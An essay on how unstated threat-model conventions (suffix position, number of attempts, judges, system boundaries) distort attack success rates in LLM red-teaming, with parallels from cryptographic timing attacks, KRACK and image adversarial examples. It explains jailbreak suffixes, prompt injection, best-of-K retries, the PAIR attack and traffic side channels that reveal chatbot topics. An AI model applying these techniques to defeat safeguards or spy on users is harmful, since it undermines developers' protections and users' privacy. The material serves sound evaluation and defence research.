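# How Threat Model Conventions Hide Attack Dimensions in AI Safety Evaluations

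## What a threat model fixes and what an attack success rate measures

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary, and follows its spread to computer security, airport security and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Red teaming a chatbot often produces a single number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which the evaluator judges that an attack succeeded. Developers cite it to argue that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers to argue that a new attack works better than an old one.

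Every ASR depends on a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what counts as success. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the threat model "bounds the scope of the evaluation" and uses a bank vault as an example. A bank worried about burglars gives its testers lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a persuasive caller gives them personnel files. Testers with lockpicks will probably never learn that an employee can be talked into opening the vault.

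*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences against manipulated inputs, divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It also gives a scientific reason for writing the threat model down. Without one, a claim that a system is robust is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can alter the system itself.

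### A chatbot test and what it fixes

A chat model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text converted into numbers. This sequence includes the operator's instructions, the user's message and any document the model has to read. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, usually picking each one at random according to probabilities it computes from everything before it.

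After a model has learned language from a large body of text and learned to follow instructions, developers train it further, largely on human feedback, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This safety training makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it for every harmful request.

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. One common kind uses an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker adds to the end of a request to defeat the refusal. Attackers usually find these strings by automatic search. In prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, to turn the model against the user's intent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and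 Innovation, attributes this weakness to combining trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single sequence.

Suppose an evaluator tests a new chatbot before release. She adds the same known suffix to 100 harmful requests, sends each one once in a fresh conversation, and has a classifier decide whether each reply complied. The classifier flags eight replies as compliant, so she reports an ASR of 8%. That figure depends on seven choices, whether or not she made them consciously.

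| What the evaluator fixes | Her choice | What a real attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | An answer to one of 100 listed requests | Ask for something that is not on the list |
| Knowledge | One published suffix, no information about this model's defences | Study the defences and design an attack around them |
| Access | The chat window | Use a programming interface with more settings |
| Permitted inputs | One wording, with the suffix at the end | Reword the request or place the suffix elsewhere |
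| Attack budget | One message and one response | Try a thousand times, or keep the conversation going |
| System boundary | The model alone | Go through the search tool or files connected to it |
| Judge | An automatic classifier | Use an answer that the classifier marked as a refusal |

The attack budget covers the attempts, turns, queries and computation that the evaluator allows the attacker. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. Verma and colleagues order attacks by the access they require. Almost anyone can type into an application, while tampering with training data or a model's internals takes an insider or a state. Carlini and colleagues follow an old principle of cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They therefore want evaluators to run adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the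 particular defence being tested. The imagined evaluator took the easier option of a static attack set, a fixed collection of known attacks that evaluators reuse from one evaluation to the next. Hers was very small, with only one suffix.

She probably chose the requests deliberately, and a careful write-up would list them. But she may have put the suffix at the end only because the word "suffix" suggests it, and sent one message only because her software sends one message. Choices made this way are framing conventions, the parts of a threat model that evaluators fix by habit and seldom state or vary.

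Such habits spread partly through software, because an evaluator who downloads a tool also adopts its design choices. CSET's author examined 23 red-teaming resources and argues that each tool has a threat model built into it. Benchmark-style tools come with a fixed set of prompts and may be unable to test multi-turn conversations. More than half of the tools used an AI model as the judge, and none provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring.

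An attack dimension is anything an attacker can vary, such as position, wording, number of turns or number of attempts. A blind spot is an attack dimension that an evaluation holds fixed although real attackers can vary it and results depend on it. The day our evaluator ran her test doesn't qualify, because attackers can choose any day but we have no reason to think the day affects the result. The model's internal weights would affect the result a great deal, but most attackers cannot access them if the developer keeps them on its own servers. The position of the suffix could be a blind spot, since any user can move it, but her test cannot show whether results depend on the position because she never varied it.

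Some defences against backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data, rely on a similar assumption about position. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes methods that try to reconstruct the pattern that triggers the behaviour, assuming that the pattern sits at a fixed location in the poisoned samples. It adds that newer triggers, which have no fixed pattern, would pose problems for this approach.

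### The formal version

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the threat model for jailbreaking as M = (s, D, C).

- **s** is the success criterion. It takes a response and the request behind it, and returns 1 if the response is undesirable in the sense the evaluator cares about and 0 if it is not.
- **D** is the distribution of goals, the population of harmful requests from which the test requests should come.
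- **C** is the set of conditions: the constraints, resources, information and other factors that govern the attack.

In the table above, the goal belongs to s and D. Knowledge, access, permitted inputs, budget and system boundary belong to C. The judge is a practical substitute for s.

Given M, a model, and an attack method, the quantity to measure is α, the probability that a request drawn from D and attacked under C produces a response for which s equals 1. Nobody observes α directly, so the evaluator estimates it using a list of 100 requests in place of D and a judge J in place of s. Her ASR is the share of the list for which J returns 1. It estimates α much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among patients in general. The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, because the rate usually counts the requests that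 an attacker got answered, not the individual attacks that worked.

Problems with D can make the estimate wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published test set against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying would clearly violate the policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a high ASR on that category is weak evidence of danger.

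It can also go wrong on the side of s. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, the ASR it produces on average is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two models both have a true α of 0.5. On the first model's replies, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, which gives an ASR of 0.46. On the second model's replies, it has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, which gives an ASR of 0.60. The second model looks considerably more dangerous, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Long conversations give judges more opportunities to disagree.

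Evaluators can reduce these errors by using more and better requests and a better judge. These improvements bring the ASR closer to α for the chosen M, but not for any other M. For 8 successes in 100, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%, but it accounts only for chance in which requests were selected. Moving the suffix to the beginning of the request changes C and therefore gives a different α. The 8% is evidence about this second α only if there is separate reason to believe that position makes no difference.

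Attack success rates can vary widely with test conditions, as figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a system that works through a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The two set-ups differ in more than one condition, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it does show that neither figure should be quoted as *the* success rate of prompt injection against the model.

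If a threat model is written down, it seems unfair to fault an evaluation for attacks outside it. Carlini and colleagues partly agree. If a defence's developers claim that it withstands one precisely defined kind of change to an image, a successful attack with another kind is useful research, but it does not break the defence. This reasoning works badly for framing conventions, because a reader who sees "ASR 8%" cannot tell whether an attack with the suffix in front refutes the claim or lies outside it, and the developer can decide afterwards.

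Eight genuine successes prove that the chatbot can fail, whatever else the evaluator left out. Robustness means that no permitted attack works, and she tried only one, so the 92 failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the chatbot is robust.

### One attempt and many

Two ASRs are most often incomparable because they were measured with different numbers of attempts. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer the same prompt on the next. The one-shot rate is the ASR when each request gets one attempt, and the best-of-K rate is the ASR when a request counts as broken if any of K attempts succeeds.

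Take a single request, and let p be the probability that one attempt on it succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, this gives about 10% at K = 10, 63% at K = 100 and 98% at K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues use K = 392 because one published comparison compared an attack with 392 responses per request to an attack with one. An evaluator who sends each request once would call a request with p = 0.01 safe 99 times out of 100. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, which is one reason to search for failures deliberately.

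The formula holds for one request at a time. For a whole list, the evaluator has to apply it to each request with that request's own p and then average the results, because using the average p can give a badly wrong answer. For example, one list might have ten requests with p = 0.1 each, and another might have one request that always succeeds and nine that never do. Both lists have a one-shot rate of 10%, but at ten attempts per request the first reaches 65% and the second is still at 10%.

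CAISI's data look like a mixture of the two. Its staff attacked an AI agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, essentially all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 independent attempts, so the attacks in some scenarios evidently failed almost every time.

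This unevenness can reverse a ranking. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that makes simple random changes to the text had a lower success rate than the other at one attempt but a higher one by 15, so which attack is stronger depends on the number of attempts. They also estimate the success rate at many attempts from results at fewer, by modeling the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly as N^(−a). A smaller a means that more requests have p close to zero, so the success rate rises more slowly. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66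 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

An evaluator who has stored a batch of responses to a request can compute the success rate for smaller budgets exactly. If k of the m stored responses are successes, the probability that a random selection of K responses contains at least one success is 1 − C(m − k, K) / C(m, K), where C(m, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from m. With 25 stored responses and 2 successes, the best-of-5 success rate for that request is about 37%.

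*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this formula, warns that the result describes an attacker with K attempts only if the stored responses come from attempts that differ. Either the attack must vary the prompt at random, or the model or its defences must respond at random. Otherwise, all K attempts are identical, and the evaluator has tested only one.

The usual rule, which counts a request as broken after any single success, is a choice. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a request counts only if all K attempts succeed. With five attempts, a request with p = 0.9 has a 99.999% chance of counting as broken under the usual rule and a 59% chance under the strict one. The strict rule suits someone who wants to know whether an attack is reliable. The usual rule fits an attacker who needs one good answer and loses little when an attempt fails, which is the attacker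 most safety evaluations model.

### A new dimension or more attempts

Suppose the imagined evaluator drops her convention about position and tries the suffix at the end, at the start and in the middle of each request, counting a request as broken if any of the three works. Her ASR goes up. This could be because position matters, or only because the attacker got three attempts instead of one. Whenever an evaluator relaxes a convention and reports a higher rate, the rise is evidence of a blind spot in the new dimension only to the extent that extra attempts cannot explain it.

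The invented results below, for ten requests, show what she needs to compare. A tick means that the request broke.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End, one try | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | 40% |
| Start, one try | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 30% |
| Middle, one try | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 30% |
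| Any of the three positions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 70% |
| End, three tries | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | 60% |

The best single variant breaks 40% of the requests. The union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one of the attack variants tested, is 70%. Three tries at the end position reach 60%, so at an equal number of attempts, varying the position adds 10 points rather than 30. With ten requests, that is one request. Requests 6 and 7 are more suggestive, because they were broken in the middle position but not in three tries at the end. However, a request with a 30% chance of being broken per attempt would remain unbroken after three tries about a third of the time. The evaluator would need more requests and more repetitions to conclude that position matters.

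In 2019, Carlini and colleagues were already asking evaluators to take the most successful attack on each example and then average over examples, instead of averaging each attack over all the examples and reporting the strongest. Language-model researchers have been careless about the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used both for the first measure, the union over attack variants, and for the success rate of the best single variant.

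Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose union coverage as a standard figure alongside the best and average ASR. One of their tests used PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds based on the target's replies. PAIR comes with three sets of instructions for the attacking model. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best set broke 69% of 100 requests after three rounds, and the three sets together broke 88%.

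A defender who had planned around 69% would have underestimated the exposure by 19 points. Those extra points do not show that the choice of instructions matters, because the 88% comes from three runs and the 69% from one. If the best set had the same 69% chance of succeeding on every request, three independent runs of it would succeed at least once on 97% of requests. If it always succeeded on some requests and never on the others, three runs would still reach only 69%. The 88% lies between these two figures, so the evaluation also needed to run the best set three times as a control.

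The choice of remedy depends on whether the rise in attack success comes from retries or from where the attacker puts the text. If retries explain most of the rise, limiting repeated attempts and monitoring for them should remove much of the danger. These measures do little against an attacker who succeeds on the first try by putting the text somewhere nobody tested.

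## Computer security: systems proved secure and broken from outside the proof

Cryptographers state their threat models more exactly than almost anyone else who deals with attackers. A security proof starts from a threat model, called a security definition, and shows that any attacker who fits the definition and breaks the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts consider infeasible. The proof does not cover an attacker who can do even one thing more than the definition allows.

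Cryptography also makes it fairly easy to tell a new attack dimension from extra attempts. Designers choose keys long enough that extra guesses don't help, so when an attacker breaks a system, the cause is usually something other than repeated guessing.

### The time a calculation takes

Diffie-Hellman and RSA are two of the oldest public-key systems. In both, someone with a secret number x takes a number y and computes y^x mod n, the remainder left after dividing y to the power x by n. An eavesdropper may know y and n. In the 1990s nobody knew a feasible way to recover x from y, n and the result if the numbers were large enough. Nobody had proved that no such method exists, but the assumption had a good record. It applied only to attackers who could see the numbers but could not measure how long the computation took.

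In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* considered an attacker who can measure how long a computation takes. To compute y^x, where x is secret, a computer goes through the binary digits of x one at a time, squaring a running value at each digit and also multiplying by y if the digit is 1. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on its inputs. An attacker who already knows the first few digits of x can repeat the victim's calculation up to that point and work out which values of y would make the next multiplication slow. If the victim's total time tends to be longer for those values, the multiplication probably took place, so the next digit is probably 1. The attacker can then use the same measurements to find the following digit.

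A single multiplication rarely stands out in the total time, so Kocher used the variance of the timings. For each guess at the digits so far, the attacker subtracts the time those steps should have taken from every measured total. If the newest digit is correct, the variance of the remaining times falls by the variance of one step, but if it is wrong, the subtracted times are unrelated to the victim's computation and the variance rises by the same amount. The attacker can also detect a mistake later, because after a wrong digit no further guess lowers the variance.

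Kocher timed a cryptographic toolkit called RSAREF on a 120 MHz Pentium PC. One operation with a 256-bit secret took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds. From 250 such timings, his formula predicted that the right guess would beat a wrong one 84% of the time, and it did in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. Someone guessing the whole secret blindly would face 2^256 possibilities and learn nothing useful from each failure, so no realistic number of retries could account for the timing attack's advantage.

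Kocher wrote in 1996 that people already knew timing could carry data out of a protected system, but that intuition suggested it would reveal very little about a key, such as how many of its bits are 1. Omitting timing from the threat model was therefore closer to a framing convention than to an oversight, because people knew about the channel and assumed it leaked too little to matter.

The obvious repair is to make every operation take the same time. Kocher thought this would be hard to achieve, because compilers and memory caches introduce timing variations, and slow, because every operation has to take as long as the slowest case. Random delays give limited protection, since an attacker can average them out. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise. If 1,000 measurements can break a system whose timings vary by 10 milliseconds, adding a random delay that varies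 by a second raises the requirement to about ten million. That is more than most attackers can collect, but far below the safety margin cryptographers usually want. Kocher preferred blinding, in which the system multiplies y by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects for it afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows which multiplication the machine is doing. Neither the attack nor these defenses changed how hard it is to compute x from the numbers alone.

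### When a device installs a key

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, was backed by security proofs. When a phone joins a network, it and the router perform a four-message handshake, which confirms that both know the password and produces a fresh key from a shared secret and two random numbers. A separate protocol then uses the key to encrypt each packet. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, the slides for a paper written with Frank Piessens, Vanhoef (2017) explains why people trusted the design. Researchers had proved that the negotiated key stays secret, others had proved the encryption protocol secure, and in over a decade nobody had found an attack apart from guessing passwords.

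The encryption protocol combines the key with a packet counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits that masks the packet's contents. The counter must never repeat under the same key. If it does, two packets get the same mask, and an eavesdropper can combine them to cancel it out. An eavesdropper who knows or can guess the contents of one packet can then read the other.

Radio links lose messages, so a router that gets no answer to the third handshake message sends it again. An attacker within radio range could force this by blocking the phone's answer. When the phone received the message again, it reinstalled the same key, which reset the packet counter to its starting value. The phone then encrypted further packets with masks it had already used. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, an article from the formal verification company Galois, describes the result as a total loss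 of the privacy the protocol was meant to guarantee. Websites that used their own encryption still had that protection, though attackers could sometimes get around it too.

*Falling through the KRACKs*, a 2017 blog post, asks how the attack got past a formal proof. The handshake proof covered who can learn the key. Its model did not include the step in which a device installs the key, so it could not require that the key be installed only once. The encryption proof assumed a counter that never repeats and left the rest of the system to supply it. Both theorems still hold, and the attack reveals neither the password nor the key. As Vanhoef points out, nobody had proved that the two parts were secure in combination.

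Repeating a single message was enough to expose this flaw, which ten years of password guessing would not have revealed. The fix was a small change that stopped devices from resetting the counter for a key already in use.

### What an encrypted chat still gives away

Chatbot services encrypt their traffic with TLS, which hides a message's contents but not its length, because the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a constant. Web pages have leaked information this way for years. Chatbots leak more because they stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it.

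Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, found that OpenAI, Microsoft and several other vendors were sending tokens in a way that revealed each token's length to an eavesdropper. By their count, the sentence "She has a ____ and a ____", with nouns of four and five letters, has 795,600 grammatical completions. To choose among such possibilities, they trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths back into text. On 10,000 GPT-4 responses, it recovered the topic of the opening segment, roughly a sentence, in 55% of cases and nearly the exact wording in 29%. For whole responses, the success rate was 38%. "Success" here means a similarity score above a threshold that they acknowledge setting subjectively.

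Grouping tokens hides their individual lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the overall pattern of a reply still reveals its subject. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted data, and trained classifiers to pick out the conversations about money laundering. They held back 20 of the 100 versions from training so that the classifiers had to recognise new wordings.

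Their score was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% in this set-up. The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models and above 97% on 17. (McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 exceeded 98%, but their results table has 12.) The lowest score, for one of Amazon's models, was 71%.

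Nearly half of the conversations in this data set were about money laundering, a topic an internet provider would see very rarely. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models they report 100% precision while catching 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations. For several models, the projected precision falls straight from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the relevant conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would produce that drop. So "100%" seems to mean no false alarms in a sample of roughly that size, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 780. At that rate an eavesdropper would wrongly flag about 13 unrelated conversations for each relevant one in the traffic. Microsoft's blog post on the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), includes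 the caveat that these are projections from limited data. On the other hand, accuracy was still rising with more training data, and the researchers did not test longer conversations, which probably leak more.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes by October. Some other providers declined, and some never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed piece. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. On OpenAI's version, sending five tokens at a time or injecting fake packets worked about as well, but the fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

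Microsoft nevertheless considers the remaining risk no longer practical. The study's own projections give that judgement some support, even though the drop was less than five points. For an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the relevant conversations, projected precision was 100% against all 17 models that scored above 97%, but 4% or less against the 11 models below 94%. Padding leaves the timing visible, so a better classifier could make the attack practical again. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone had used the attack in the wild.

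A provider's fix can also be undone before the response reaches the user. Many companies build their own chat page on another company's model. The provider may pad or group the tokens it sends to the chat page's server, but the server often passes them on to the user one by one, without padding. As with WPA2, the leak occurs where two parts connect. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, looked at seven common deployments and found full defences in only one, the large vendors' own chatbots. On a chat page they built on a GPT model, their classifier picked the correct topic from ten medical topics 92% of the time.

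Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, extended the measurements to groups of AI agents working together. Their classifier was up to 90.7% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task a group was doing. For ordinary chats, it was 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, compared with 17% for guessing. They ran the models on their own hardware, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list, which is much easier than finding one topic in open traffic.

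None of these eavesdroppers sends a message into the victim's conversation, so an evaluation that measures the attack budget in prompts would count no attempts.

### Stronger definitions and their critics

Cryptographers responded to attacks like these partly by rewriting their definitions. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke RSA encryption as web servers then used it. A server returned an error when a decrypted message was badly formatted. An attacker could send around a million altered versions of a recorded message and note which ones caused an error. Each reply revealed a little about the original message, and together they were enough to work out its contents.

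Security against chosen-plaintext attacks, a common definition, lets the attacker encrypt any message and requires that the encryptions of two messages be indistinguishable. It doesn't account for what the attacker can learn from the receiver's reactions. The stronger definition, security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, also lets the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted except the target. Theorists had developed it years before Bleichenbacher's attack, after which it became the normal requirement for public-key encryption. The definition is deliberately generous to the attacker, since hardly any real server decrypts messages for strangers. But a system that meets it also withstands an attacker who sees only error messages, or some other reaction that nobody has thought of yet.

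Even this attacker cannot measure how long the computation takes. Leakage models allow something similar by giving the attacker a limited amount of information about the secret computation, and the proof has to hold for any leak within that limit. Engineers have to measure whether a particular chip stays within the limit.

Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 for military ciphers, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kocher likewise assumed that the attacker knows the design, and added that an attacker could probably infer it from the timings. Weiss and colleagues' results suggest how much such knowledge helps an attacker. Their model recovered the topic of 5% of opening segments when trained on ordinary web text, and 55% when trained on GPT-4's own responses, which any subscriber can collect. An evaluator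 who assumed an ignorant eavesdropper would have reported about a tenth of the exposure. The demand for adaptive attacks on AI defences rests on the same reasoning.

Some cryptographers doubt that better definitions solve the problem. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argue that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to real systems and frequently produces confusing and misleading papers. They accept that the formal results sometimes agree with common sense, though in other cases they find informal but convincing reasons to reject what the word "proof" suggests. Their later retrospective, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, begins its chapter on inadequate definitions with side channels.

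Critics also object to security definitions that cover only one user. Suppose a million people each have an 80-bit key, and an attacker can check one guess against all of them at once. Finding a particular person's key takes up to 2^80 guesses, but finding any one person's key takes only about 2^60. This is the best-of-K problem with many targets in place of many attempts.

The critique was controversial among cryptographers and drew a rebuttal, according to Crypto Wiki. The WPA2 case supports both sides. Many people took "proved secure" to cover the whole system, the kind of misunderstanding Koblitz and Menezes complain about. But because the proofs came with explicit models, Vanhoef and Piessens could say exactly which step was missing, and others could add it. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to include the reinstallation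 attack, and showed that the patched protocol resists it. Still, an explicit model makes an omission possible to find but doesn't ensure that anyone looks for it, and the original proofs had been public for over a decade before anyone noticed the gap.

It helps if the people who write a threat model also list what they left out. Yan and Zhang (2026) do this in *Mirage* for another timing leak in AI services. To save computation, some providers reuse stored work when a new prompt begins like an earlier one, even one from a different customer. The reply then comes faster, which lets an ordinary customer test guesses about what someone else has typed. Yan and Zhang prove that recovering a long secret this way takes many different guesses. Once the guesses exceed a budget, their system delays its replies so that a correct guess looks like a wrong one. Averaging defeats the random delays in Kocher's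 example, but it should gain the attacker very little here because the delays imitate the real distribution of slow replies.

Their threat model excludes hardware side channels, anything leaked before the budget runs out, and the number of tokens in a reply. McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 attack that exploits the last of these. Researchers estimated the number of tokens from the total response time, and from that inferred which language a user was translating into.

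## Computer vision: a decade of measuring small changes to pixels

Much of the research on attacking image classifiers also uses an exact threat model, and most researchers have used the same one for about a decade. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing a correctly labelled picture too slightly for a person to notice could make the classifier return a different label. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an adversarial example. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the literature on resisting such inputs would probably pass 8,000 papers by 2024.

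### The standard rules

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Call this list x and the attacker's list of changes δ. The ℓp norm gives the size of the change:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change counts for more, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value.

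Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data and may add any δ whose norm is at most a bound ε. The attacker then looks for the worst permitted change:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier assigns y a lower probability. The permitted pictures form a "ball" around x. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, which means no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

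These rules have advantages. If ε is small, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after the change, so nobody has to label it again. An attacker can search the ball with calculus. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method, the attacker works out which way to nudge each value to raise the loss, takes a small step, returns to the nearest permitted picture if the step has left the ball, and repeats. Defenders use the same procedure for adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked pictures. Readers can directly compare results from two papers that use the same p and ε. Because a simple inequality defines the ball, researchers can sometimes prove that the classifier gives every picture inside it the same label. Defences with such a proof are called certified.

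Papers often stated p and ε, so readers could see the bound. The framing convention was the assumption behind the bound, that an attacker makes a small change to a picture someone else chose.

### Attackers with no reason to be subtle

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which cited security as their motivation. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. In many of their examples, an attacker benefits from being hard to notice, for example through deniability, but can still succeed with a more visible change. The paper sorts attackers by how much freedom they have.

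| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes no human can detect (indistinguishable) | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content (content-preserving) | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks or sounds genuine (non-suspicious) | Entering a guarded building in disguise, past a face recognition system that bans the attacker |
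| Any input that carries certain content (content-constrained) | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all (unconstrained) | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The standard rules can differ greatly from what attackers do in practice. Someone pirating a boxing match can make large, obvious changes to the video, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping or footage filmed off a television screen. A spammer creates the whole image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

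Defence papers often mentioned an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs fall over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists tiny alterations but misreads ordinary signs more often may not be an improvement.

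Even when an attacker wants to be subtle, the norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone would notice a one-pixel sideways shift in a CIFAR-10-sized picture that is black on the left and white on the right, but the shift moves 96 colour values from one end of the scale to the other. The ℓ∞ change is 1, about 32 times the usual bound. The ℓ2 change is √96, or about 9.8, compared with a commonly used bound of 0.5. An ε large enough to allow the shift would also allow pictures that look plainly different.

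In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model makes a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary pictures. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in the paper with judging defences by this attack. He argues that an attacker benefits most from errors that are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that developers should weight errors on ordinary pictures and errors under attack by how often they expect an attacker. In his example, one defence is worth the accuracy it loses on ordinary pictures only if attackers who follow the standard rules supply at least 7.1% of the inputs.

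Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it within its ℓ∞ bound. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only background pixels, leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six tries. By Carlini and colleagues' rule, neither result breaks the defence, because its developers never claimed it would resist such changes. But it would have given very little protection to anyone who relied on it to filter banned images.

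### Rotations, stickers and artificial snow

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. They searched this range using one random choice, the worst of ten random choices, a 200-step gradient search like PGD, and all 775 combinations on a grid. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifiers still labelled correctly, so a lower figure means the attack succeeded more often.

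| Classifier's training | Unmodified | One random change | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 80.2 | 58.3 | 19.4 | 33.2 | 6.0 |
| On randomly rotated and shifted pictures | 90.0 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 58.9 |

The effect of the new dimension is easier to separate from the effect of extra attempts with these classifiers than with a chatbot, because they always give the same answer to the same picture. Submitting the unmodified picture 775 times would leave accuracy at 92.6%. A single random rotation and shift, which gives the attacker no extra attempts, lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 32 points. The rest of the drop comes from searching, which helps only because the attacker can move the picture.

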